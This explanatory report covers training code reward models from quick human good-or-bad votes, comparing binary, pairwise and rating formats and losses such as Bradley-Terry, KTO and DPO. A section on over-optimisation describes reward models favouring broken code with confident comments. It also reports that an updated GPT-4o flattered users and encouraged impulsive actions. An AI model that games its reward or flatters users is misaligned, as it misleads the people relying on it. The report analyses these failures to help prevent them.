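The original voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, so replacing the voters with experts would have changed little. These kappas are far above the 0.14 that the 390 programmers reached on single Java snippets. Running the code may explain part of the difference, but these voters also could check the programs against a request and only had to choose between two programs. The remaining disagreements came mainly from pairs in which both programs worked but handled inputs, errors or the user's clicks differently.

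Agreement doesn't prove that the votes were right, because there were no known correct answers to check them against. In 5,557 recorded sessions with these web pages, games and other interactive programs, 72% of the interactions lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank page or a button that doesn't work, but not to find an error that appears only with unusual input.

Running the code helps most when it produces something to look at, and more than half of the requests were for web pages or games. A function that returns a list displays nothing to try out. The invented team could show a sample call beside each function, such as `moving_average([2, 4, 6, 8], 2)` with the result `[3.0, 5.0]`, but a rater would still have to work out that 7 is missing. Once somebody on the team has worked out the right answer, a program can compare it with the result without using any of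 the rater's ten seconds.

### Whether code that looks readable is easy to understand

People want readable code because they expect it to be easier to understand. Researchers can test whether it is by asking people what a piece of code does and timing their answers. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) reviewed experiments on what makes code easier to read and found that 83.3% measured whether people got something right, such as a program's output, and 55.6% asked for opinions.

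Perceived and actual understandability can differ for the same code. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) therefore measures them separately. Perceived understandability is a binary label for whether a programmer thinks they have understood a snippet. For actual understandability, the programmer answers three questions about what the code does, and the snippet counts as easy only if at least two answers are correct.

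In their experiment on comments, Börstler and Paech found no significant relationship between how readable students thought a method was and how long they took to read it, or how well they later filled in its missing parts. The experiment used only five methods, so it could have missed a modest link. In a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of a Study about the Impact of Method Chaining and Comments*, comments changed how well students understood the code but not how readable they found it.

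Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 20 students as they worked through 12 Java snippets, some with comments and some without. The students said that the comments helped, but the effect on their measured performance ranged from a 30% drop to a 34% gain, depending on the snippet. The students weren't ignoring the comments, which drew up to 23% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot).

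Some evidence suggests that ratings track difficulty, though less well than timed answers do. Arvan and colleagues compared students' results with the senior engineers' ranking of eight Java methods using Kendall's correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of methods in the same order. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a correlation of 0.86 means that about 26 pairs are in the same order, and 0.50 means that about 21 are.

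| What the students did | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time taken to predict the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Rating of how hard the questions were | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was to understand | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Correct answers to questions about syntax | −0.37 |

The syntax questions asked about surface facts, such as whether a particular name appears in a condition. Students tended to answer them slightly better on the methods that the engineers found harder, so answering them correctly is a poor sign of understanding the code. With only eight methods, the two correlations of 0.50 and the one for the syntax questions could be due to chance, and the engineers' ranking is also an opinion.

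Cognitive Complexity is an automatically computed score that rises with the number of branches and loops in a piece of code, and rises faster when they are nested. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) combined four studies with 203 snippets and found an average correlation of −0.29 between this score and people's ratings of how easy the code was to understand. More complex code tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was too weak for the score to replace the raters.

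Votes on readability therefore show which code programmers like the look of. The invented team can test whether that code is also easier to understand. It picks 20 functions that at least eight of nine raters approved and 20 of similar length that at most two approved, then asks ten new programmers to predict what each function returns for a given input. At two minutes per answer, the 400 answers take about 13 hours. If the programmers are no quicker with the approved functions, the reward model will be learning little more than programmers' taste.

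### Faults outside the snippet

Some faults don't appear in the snippet, however long a rater looks. Even if somebody fixes the bug in `moving_average` and makes it fast, it may still be a bad addition to a project that already has a function for the same job, called `rolling_mean`, in another file. When a programmer later changes how one of them handles missing values, the other keeps its old behaviour, and two reports based on the same data stop matching.

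Architecture, meaning how a program divides its work among its parts, is just as hard to see in a snippet. The second `get_users` function from earlier has clear names and closes the security hole in the first, but it queries the database directly. If the project's other database requests all go through a module that checks whether the user has permission to see the records, this function skips that check, and only someone who knows about the module would object.

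Code also has to fit the conventions of the program around it. A function that returns prices in dollars is fine by itself but causes a serious bug in a program that stores every price in cents.

The surrounding code can also make a fault less serious than it looks in the snippet. The security hole in the first `get_users` function is dangerous only if somebody outside the program can choose the ids. If the only code that calls the function passes whole numbers straight from the same database, an attacker cannot exploit it. A "bad" vote is still sensible, since another programmer may later call the function differently, but it overstates the present danger.

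CodePrefBench can't show how well people judge any of this, because it uses only self-contained code. Liu and colleagues list the missing context as a limitation. Software that reads whole files or projects can find some of these faults. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) tested several such tools on 304 of the Java files that Schnappinger and colleagues' experts had rated for maintainability. One tool, CodeScene, checks Java code for 25 warning signs, including duplicated code and classes that do too much. Its score matched the experts' majority verdict better than the average expert did.

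Two of the three researchers work for the company that makes CodeScene, so an independent test would be more convincing. The choice of tool also matters, because SonarQube, another popular analyser, raised many false alarms in their study.

### Dividing the work between raters and tools

Raters should decide what depends on a reader's judgement, and the team should measure the rest wherever it can.

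| Attribute | What should decide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Raters | Tastes differ, and liking code isn't the same as understanding it |
| Correctness | Tests based on the task the code was written for | They cover only the inputs somebody thought of |
| Efficiency | A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time and memory | Results depend on the machine and the data |
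| Security | An analyser, with an expert to check its warnings | Analysers miss some holes and raise false alarms |
| Duplication | A tool that searches the whole project for similar code | It can miss two functions that do the same job in different ways |
| Architecture and fit | A maintainer who sees the code in place | Reviews are slow, and maintainers are inconsistent |

The security row includes an expert because an analyser's warnings can be wrong. Borg and colleagues cite a comparison of six analysers in which only 18% of SonarQube's warnings were correct. A team that labelled every function with a warning as bad would mislabel many good functions. Raters can still notice problems with these attributes, so if several of them reject a tidy function, it is worth running a test or asking an expert to look.

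The invented project told raters to vote "bad" if they noticed a bug, so the team can check how often they did. Of its 1,000 functions, 400 can run by themselves and came with a task description. The team writes tests for these 400 and compares the results with the majority votes:

| Majority vote | Functions tested | Failed a test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 220 | 33 | 15% |
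| Bad | 180 | 45 | 25% |

Functions with a "bad" majority failed more often, so the votes carry some information about correctness. But 33 of the 78 faulty functions, or 42%, had a "good" majority. The team changes those 33 labels to "bad". It keeps the "bad" labels on functions that passed, because a function can work and still be unpleasant to maintain.

Another 330 functions have a "good" majority but no tests. If they fail at the same 15% rate, about 50 of them contain undiscovered bugs. Collecting more ten-second votes would miss most of these bugs too. The team therefore records which labels a test has checked, so it can measure the reward model's accuracy separately on tested and untested code.

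## Training a reward model on good-or-bad labels

The invented team now has a share of "good" votes for nearly all of its 1,000 snippets, plus 33 labels that it changed to "bad" after a test failed. To train the reward model on this data, the team needs a loss, which measures how badly the model's score *r* for a snippet fits the label.

### The loss for one vote

The usual loss for a yes-or-no label treats sigmoid(*r*) as the model's predicted chance of a "good" vote. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the vote that actually came:

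loss = −ln sigmoid(*r*) if the vote is "good"

loss = −ln(1 − sigmoid(*r*)) if the vote is "bad"

A score of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance of "good". The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the vote is "good" and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if it is "bad".

Each vote pushes the score up or down with a force equal to the prediction error. At a score of 0.8, a "good" vote has an upward push of 0.31 and a "bad" vote has a downward push of 0.69. If seven of nine votes are "good", the upward pushes total 2.17 and the downward pushes total 1.38, so the score rises. The pushes balance at a score of 1.25, where the predicted chance of "good" is 78%, the same as the share of "good" votes. The team can therefore train on vote shares without changing the loss.

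### The loss for a pair

For pairwise preferences, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to turn the results of comparisons into strengths. It gives the chance that a rater prefers snippet A to snippet B as

e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ)) = sigmoid(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. The loss is again the negative logarithm:

loss = −ln sigmoid(score of preferred snippet − score of rejected snippet)

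If the preferred snippet scores 0.8 and the other 0.3, the model gives the rater's choice a 62% chance and the loss is 0.47. Scores of 100.8 and 100.3 would give the same loss because, as Lambert notes, it depends only on the difference between the scores. A model trained on pairs can therefore rank two solutions but, unlike one trained on binary labels, has no fixed score above which code counts as good.

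*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that the binary losses on a good answer and a bad one always add up to more than the pair loss on the same two answers, so reducing the binary loss far enough forces the pair loss down too. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) has a similar result for squared errors, where smaller errors in individual scores lower the limit on how badly a model can misorder pairs.

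Votes on code are too noisy for the binary loss to get close to zero, so in practice neither proof guarantees much about a particular pair. The two losses can also differ widely. If a good snippet scores 3 and a bad one scores 1, the pair loss is 0.13, but the binary losses total 1.36, mostly because the model gave the bad snippet a 73% chance of a "good" vote. Subtracting 2 from both scores cuts the binary total to 0.63 and leaves the pair loss unchanged.

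### Easy tasks and lenient raters

A "good" vote can reflect an easy task as well as good work. Suppose that code for an easy task, such as finding the largest number in a list, starts with an advantage of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and code for a hard task, such as reading dates in mixed formats, starts with a handicap of 1. A well-written solution adds 0.8 and a poor one subtracts 0.8:

| Snippet | Log-odds of "good" | Share of "good" votes |
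|---|---|---|
| Easy task, well written | 2.3 | 91% |
| Easy task, poorly written | 0.7 | 67% |
| Hard task, well written | −0.2 | 45% |
| Hard task, poorly written | −1.8 | 14% |

A reward model could learn to identify only the task, labelling all code for the easy task good and all code for the hard task bad. With equal numbers of each snippet, its labels would match 75% of the votes. Predicting the more likely vote for each snippet in the table would also match 75%, because that vote is the same for both solutions to each task. But when the code-writing model produces two solutions to one task, a reward model that identifies only the task can't distinguish the better one. The team should therefore also test its reward model on pairs of snippets from the same task.

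Asking raters to compare two solutions to the same task removes the problem, because the advantage or handicap applies to both solutions and cancels out. In the table, the solutions differ by 1.6 for either task, so the better one should win 83% of the time.

The rater's strictness also cancels, but not every kind of bias does. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) represent a rater's judgement of an answer as its true value plus a bias that can depend on both the rater and the answer. A rater who adds the same amount to every answer doesn't change the comparison, but one who adds it only to code with comments gives the commented version an unfair advantage.

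A team with binary labels can deal with these effects in several ways.

**Centring scores within a task.** When the code-writing model produces several solutions to a task, the team subtracts their average score from each. In the table, this turns 2.3 and 0.7 into 0.8 and −0.8, and does the same for the hard task. Training then rewards the better solution to each task instead of any solution to an easy task. Centring doesn't help if the reward model learned only to recognise the task, because every centred score would be zero.

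**Adding a term for each rater.** The team can include the Rasch model's thresholds in the loss by replacing sigmoid(*r*) with sigmoid(*r* − *t*), where *t* is the threshold of the rater who cast the vote. Training estimates the thresholds along with the scores, and the team discards them afterwards. If a snippet scores 0.5, a "bad" vote from a strict rater with a threshold of 1 adds only 0.47 to the loss, because that rater was likely to vote "bad". The same vote from a lenient rater with a threshold of −1 adds 1.70 and changes the score much more. This method uses the separate votes, so the team needs to keep them after combining them.

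**Pairing good and bad snippets from the same task.** Each good solution to a task can be paired with each bad one, so three good solutions and two bad ones make six pairs for training with the Bradley-Terry loss. But a task whose solutions all have the same label yields no pairs, so the easiest and hardest tasks drop out. Pairing within a task cancels the effect of its difficulty, though if different raters judged the two snippets, the labels may still differ because one rater was stricter.

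Jung and colleagues describe a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up ratings are on writing and most of its thumbs-down ratings are on code. Suppose it gives 100 answers of each kind, and 80 of the writing answers and 20 of the coding answers get a thumbs-up. Their reweighting method multiplies the weight of each thumbs-down by the odds of a thumbs-up for that kind of request. Each of the 20 thumbs-down on writing then counts four times, and each of the 80 on code counts a quarter. The weighted thumbs-down now equal the thumbs-up, at 80 each for writing and 20 each for code, so the kind of request no longer predicts the label. A small model estimates the odds from the text of the request, so the method doesn't need several answers to the same request.

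Sun and colleagues question whether raters should compare only answers to the same task. Two answers to different tasks usually differ more in value than two answers to the same task, which makes the better one easier to pick. In their worked example, raters comparing answers within a task choose correctly 67.5% of the time. If values varied as much between tasks as within them, comparing across tasks would raise that to 72.5%. But some of the extra correct choices would only identify the easier task, which does little to help train a reward model to rank two solutions to the same task.

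As an even simpler use of comparisons, the same paper proposes labelling every winner "good" and every loser "bad" and training an ordinary classifier on the individual answers. Sun and colleagues reason that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so its scores needn't be accurate probabilities. They tried both the classifier and the Bradley-Terry loss in more than 12,000 training runs, and they recommend the classifier as a more flexible alternative.

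### Allowing for wrong votes

Some votes are slips, in which the rater presses the wrong key or misreads a line. Suppose slips flip 20% of votes in both directions. If a snippet deserves a "good" vote with probability 0.9, the recorded votes will be "good" with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A model trained on these votes learns 0.74. The correction is to build the flips into the prediction. With a flip rate *f*, the predicted chance of a recorded "good" is

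*q* = *f* + (1 − 2*f*) × sigmoid(*r*),

and the loss is −ln *q* for a "good" vote and −ln(1 − *q*) for a "bad" one. The model then fits the recorded 74% by giving the snippet a score that corresponds to 90%.

The correction also makes the model less sensitive to surprising votes. At a score of 0.8 and a flip rate of 20%, the loss for a "bad" vote is 0.95 instead of 1.17. At a score of 5, it is 1.59 instead of 5.01, because the corrected model includes the chance that the vote was a slip. The loss for any one vote can't exceed −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so a few mistaken labels can't dominate the training.

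The team has to estimate the flip rate, and a wrong estimate distorts the scores. If 74% of recorded votes are "good", solving the formula for sigmoid(*r*) gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated chance that the snippet deserves "good" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible |

If the estimate is above 26%, no score fits the votes, and training pushes the score up for as long as it runs. An estimate that is too low only leaves the scores closer together than they should be, so a cautious team should err on the low side.

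The invented team can estimate the flip rate, *f*, from its repeated items. If each vote flips independently with probability *f*, two votes by the same rater on the same snippet differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). The team sets this equal to the 14% reversal rate on clear snippets and gets a flip rate of about 8%.

Even at that rate, the formula never predicts more than 92% "good" votes. A snippet with nine "good" votes out of nine exceeds this, so a network that memorised individual snippets would raise that snippet's score without limit. The team therefore stops training when the loss on held-out snippets stops falling.

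The correction doesn't change how snippets rank if error rates are the same for every snippet. Flipping 20% of the votes on each snippet moves all the probabilities towards 50% but leaves the snippets in the same order. The order also stays the same if raters approve 30% of bad code and reject 10% of good code. It can change when error rates depend on the code. In an earlier example, only 40% of raters noticed the security hole in a tidy function, so the function would get 60% "good" votes and rank above a harmless one that gets 50%. Correcting every snippet with the same flip rate would not fix that order.

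Labels that err mostly in one direction can harm training. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled each function in a program as correct or faulty, either by running tests or by asking an AI judge. The judge's labels agreed moderately well with the tests, but it called too many functions faulty, and the models trained on its labels did worse.

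### Training the code-writing model directly

A team can also skip the reward model and train the code-writing model directly on the labels. The best-known such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and scores a piece of code by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the reference is. If the model has become three times as likely to write a function, the function's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, times a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss.

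Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted the idea to single answers with a good-or-bad label. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In its basic form, the loss is

1 − sigmoid(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for a good answer

1 − sigmoid(*β*(*z* − *r*)) for a bad one,

where *β* is a constant and *z* is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy in general. If training raises the scores of good answers by crude changes that affect everything the model writes, *z* rises too and the loss doesn't improve. The model has to learn what is particular to the good answers.

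The KTO loss has no logarithm, so it largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. With *β* = 1, suppose a "good" answer has a score 5 below the reference point. The gradient pushing the score up would be 0.99 under the ordinary binary loss, but only 0.007 under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this helps when the label is wrong, but the model may also fail to learn from labels that are correct and hard to fit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO is a variant of logistic regression that gives less weight to confident examples and can weight good and bad ones differently.

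Those weights matter when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the total weight of the good examples should usually be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, each good example should count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. The invented project has about 550 good snippets and 450 bad ones, so it could leave the weights equal, since the ratio of 1.2 is already within that range.

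In tests on general chat data with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though the researchers had split each pair into two separate labels, losing the information about which answers belonged together. They then kept only one answer per request, which removed all the pairs and 72% of the data. The resulting model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are about four points, so single labels did about as well as pairs, but not clearly better.

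Jung and colleagues got less favourable results for KTO, which achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one of their two sets of paired chat data. Their own method, binary classifier optimisation, uses the ordinary binary loss with the scores from the frozen-copy comparison. It adds the reweighting described above and subtracts a constant from every score to narrow the gap between the binary and pair losses. It did about as well as DPO on the paired data.

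They also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. An AI judge then compared a small trained model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Training loss | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Binary loss alone | 12.2% |
| With the constant subtracted | 13.8% |
| With reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

KTO failed to improve the same small model on two of the three simulated collections. But Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate, so the comparison may understate how well KTO can perform.

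The gains on code are smaller. In one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on a set of school maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%, but the score on HumanEval only from 30.1% to 30.9%, which is about one more of its 164 problems solved. In *DSTC* (2024), models wrote their own tests to decide which code was good. Training on the results with either DPO or KTO raised the share of first attempts that passed, in models of 15 and 33 billion parameters.

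When one function in a program is wrong, a "bad" label for the whole program also counts against the correct functions. To address this, Nechnech and colleagues added a KTO loss for each function, based on its own tests. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.5% higher in relative terms with this method than with whole-program KTO. The gain was less than one percentage point because scores were very low, with the model solving only 5.4% of the tasks before this training.

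Training the code-writing model directly on pairs also has a weakness, because it can make the preferred solution rarer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes three possible solutions 30%, 20% and 50% of the time, and a rater prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss can fall to zero while the probabilities become 20%, 0% and 80%, which leaves most of the probability on a solution that nobody judged.

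Yin and colleagues found that imitating good examples alone worked most reliably for correctness, security and known warning signs of poor design. Imitation followed by DPO worked best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where a better solution than the example may exist. Readability seems closer to the second group, because no test can establish that a function is as readable as possible.

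The labels in these code experiments came from tests, automatic measurements or AI ratings, so the experiments can't show how well KTO would learn from people's quick votes on readability. The invented team trains a separate reward model anyway, because KTO needs the request that each piece of code answers, and the team lacks this for most of its open-source functions. Sun and colleagues also note that without a reward model it is hard to pick the best of several answers to a user's request.

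### Right-or-wrong data and ranked data

An early study seems to count against binary labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) compared models that score answers with models that imitate good ones. The scoring models did far better on data with a ranking, such as which of two summaries people preferred, but hardly better on data with a right and a wrong answer.

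For one of the right-or-wrong tests, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that had tests, deleted the function bodies, and had language models write new versions. They trained one model to imitate the versions that passed and another to score passing versions above failing ones. Each model then ranked 100 new attempts at every function in a separate test set. The two models' top-ranked attempts were correct about equally often.

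This is weak evidence about the format of the votes. The researchers used "binary" to describe the question, but they trained every scoring model on pairs, even for right-or-wrong data. They acknowledge that predicting whether each example is correct would have suited that data better. They also remark that passing tests is binary but code quality looks like a continuum. If so, good-or-bad votes on quality would be closer to their ranked data. Their imitation model was also hard to beat because it had already been trained on a lot of Python.

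The same study found a use for binary data as a first stage of training. Before training a scoring model on a small set of human preferences, the researchers trained it on millions of comparisons from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. They tried training it to rank each pair of texts, and also just to label the better text "good" and the worse one "bad". The good-or-bad version led to accuracy about 5% higher after training on 500 pairs of human preferences, and 2% higher after 5,000. Their explanation is that a model has to partly unlearn a detailed ranking from one source before it can rank something else. A team with many quick votes and a few careful comparisons could train on the votes first, then the comparisons.

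Later work has weakened the case for always collecting pairs. Results for KTO and binary classifier optimisation suggest that single labels can train a chatbot about as well as pairs when the training accounts for differences between tasks. None of these studies made the same comparison for code quality using human votes.

### Optimising against the reward model's errors

A reward model that is nearly always right can still do damage, because training searches for high scores and some of the highest come from its mistakes. Suppose the quality of a model's solutions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores nearly all of them perfectly. One solution in 1,000 has a long, confident comment above code that doesn't work. Its quality is −3, but the reward model gives it a 6. If the team generates several solutions and keeps the one with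 the highest score, it gets:

| Solutions generated | Chance that the broken kind wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the code rises and then falls sharply, which researchers call over-optimisation. Training the code-writing model makes this worse than the table suggests, because each broken solution that gets a high score makes similar ones more common. Over-optimisation probably starts with surface features, such as comments, that the reward model may have learned to favour from biased votes.

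Accuracy on held-out labels gives little warning of over-optimisation, since a mistake on one snippet in 1,000 barely lowers it. Paul and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model's training loss is a poor guide to how well it works later, and that accuracy on pairs can miss over-optimisation. The usual safeguard is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the code-writing model moves away from its starting point. This limits how far the model can go in search of higher scores, but it also holds back real improvements.

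A similar problem arose outside code in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

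OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the flattering update. Results from its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead. It finished the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

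One reason the user trial was a weak check is that OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in the trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

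A ten-second vote on code is also short-term feedback, so the invented team could repeat OpenAI's mistake if it checked its trained model with more of these votes. Instead, at regular points in the training, the team runs tests on the model's new code and has its three careful programmers compare that code with the starting model's, with no time limit and without knowing which model wrote which. If the reward model's scores keep rising but the programmers stop preferring the new code, the team goes back to the last version they preferred and collects fresh labels on the code that the reward model scored too highly.

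## Binary votes compared with richer feedback

The invented project's 25 hours of voting could have produced other kinds of label. Suppose that comparing two snippets takes as long as voting on both, that rating one from 1 to 5 takes 15 seconds, and that a vote with a written reason takes two minutes. The same 25 hours would then buy:

| Format | Time per label | Labels in 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
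| Good-or-bad vote | 10 seconds | 9,000 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 15 seconds | 6,000 |
| Choice between two solutions | 20 seconds | 4,500 |
| Vote with a written reason | 2 minutes | 750 |

No published experiment seems to have compared code reward models trained on quick good-or-bad votes with ones trained on richer human labels for the same code. The nearest evidence comes from chatbot answers, slower judgements of code, and labels based on tests.

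### Choosing the better of two solutions

Researchers often collect comparisons because they assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes. There is also a statistical argument for comparisons. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the well-written solution to a task won 83% of comparisons with the poorly written one. A team with binary labels would instead collect one vote on each solution, prefer the one with the "good" vote, and toss a coin if both votes were the same. Adding a task of average difficulty, where the two solutions get 69% and 31% "good" votes, gives these results:

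| Task | Both votes are the same | Two votes pick the better solution | One comparison picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 62% | 83% |
| Average | 43% | 69% | 83% |
| Hard | 54% | 65% | 83% |

Votes do worst on the easy task, because raters usually approve both solutions. Even on the average task, the team would need three votes on each solution (a minute of rater time) to do about as well as one 20-second comparison.

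This calculation assumes that people are no more erratic when they compare than when they vote. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether comparisons are more reliable. They took 720 requests to a chatbot, each with two answers, and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they also compared the same answers in pairs and marked how much better the preferred one was. Two people labelled every item in each format.

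People agreed with each other about as much when rating answers as when comparing them. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev also used the ratings to infer which answer in each pair a person preferred, if either. Two people agreed on 54% of pairs when preferences were inferred this way and 59% when they compared the answers directly, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data.

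The five-point scale probably helped the single ratings. Someone who finds two answers acceptable can give one a 4 and the other a 3, while binary votes would record both as "good". The study is therefore stronger evidence for judging items one at a time than for limiting judgements to two options. It also used chatbot answers instead of code.

The two formats measured somewhat different things. A person's preference in one format matched their preference in the other on only 60% of pairs, barely more often than two different people agreed within one format. Items that divided people in one format often didn't divide them in the other, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was just 0.2. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the labels from both formats, overall agreement did not change. A team that switches formats halfway through a project shouldn't treat the old and new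 labels as interchangeable.

Comparing two snippets doesn't show whether the winner is any good. The team can easily fix part of this by adding a "neither is acceptable" button, but it still wouldn't know whether the loser of an ordinary comparison was acceptable. To decide which functions to keep in a collection of training code, the team needs to know whether each one is acceptable, and a good-or-bad vote records that directly.

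### Ratings on a scale

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same chatbot answers. Raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not call the answers equal, though they could reject both. The researchers sent each pair to between three and five people.

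They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 of these pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Which answer was better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

The 0.3-point gap between ratings and preferences with strength could easily be due to chance. Leaving out preference strength lowered the score by 1.2 points. Combining the formats worked best, probably because each contained information the other lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

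Binary votes also don't record how good or bad a rater thinks a snippet is, but with nine votes per snippet, the share of "good" votes is a kind of rating. A team that plans to collect only one label per snippet therefore has more reason to use a scale.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found in their early experiments that converting ratings into preferences afterwards produced weaker models. They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. Filtering their data also raised the measured agreement without making the raters more reliable. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw preferences to 0.84 when the researchers kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. It rose to 0.88 when they removed pairs whose average showed no clear preference.

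Two studies of Java methods can inform the choice of scale. In *Source Code Metrics and Maintainability*, Hegedűs, Bakota and colleagues had 35 IT professionals judge methods from two Java systems, then predicted those judgements from simple measurements such as size and complexity. Sorting methods into good, average and bad seemed to work, and finer scales did worse. But in a later paper, *Towards Building Method Level Maintainability Models Based on Expert Evaluations*, Hegedűs, Ladányi and colleagues explain that almost 70% of the methods were in the "good" class. The model had put nearly every method in that class and found too few of the bad ones, which it was mainly meant to find.

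The later paper returned to a scale from 0 to 10 and changed who did the scoring. The researchers trained the same kind of model on three sets of scores and averaged its results over five aspects of maintainability:

| Who scored the methods | Scores per method | Correlation between predictions and scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 experts | 1 | 0.47 | 1.8 points |
| One engineer | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 points |
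| 232 students | Usually 7 or more | 0.61 | 0.9 points |

The model could predict one engineer's scores, or the average of several students' scores, better than single scores from many different experts. So the fine scale had failed earlier at least partly because each expert used it differently and only one expert scored each method. But predictable scores aren't necessarily right. One engineer's habits are predictable even if they are odd, and that engineer judged a different program. Averaging the students' scores also pulls them closer together, which automatically shrinks the errors. The result still suggests that a team should get several opinions on each snippet before it worries about how many points the scale has.

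Binary labels work well when the line between good and bad is clearly defined. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained code reward models on pairs in which one solution passed every test and the other failed at least one. A variant also counted a solution as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests. The stricter version worked better, both for training a code-writing model and for picking the best of several solutions, probably because a solution that passes most tests can still contain a logical error, so the looser rule put faulty code among the good examples. Both versions used binary labels, so the experiment compares cutoffs rather than binary labels and ratings. It does show that a vague or lenient definition of "good" can harm the model, and raters' votes have no cutoff as definite as passing every test.

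### Written reasons and edits

A rater who dislikes the name `r` and one who has found a security hole would press the same key, but a written reason tells them apart. It can also show that a rater reached the right verdict by accident. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes HelpSteer3, a more recent collection of human preferences in which professional annotators wrote such explanations for every pair of answers.

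Training a reward model on people's reasons as well as their preferences can make it perform worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both, and trained a model to write out the human's reason and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better answer.

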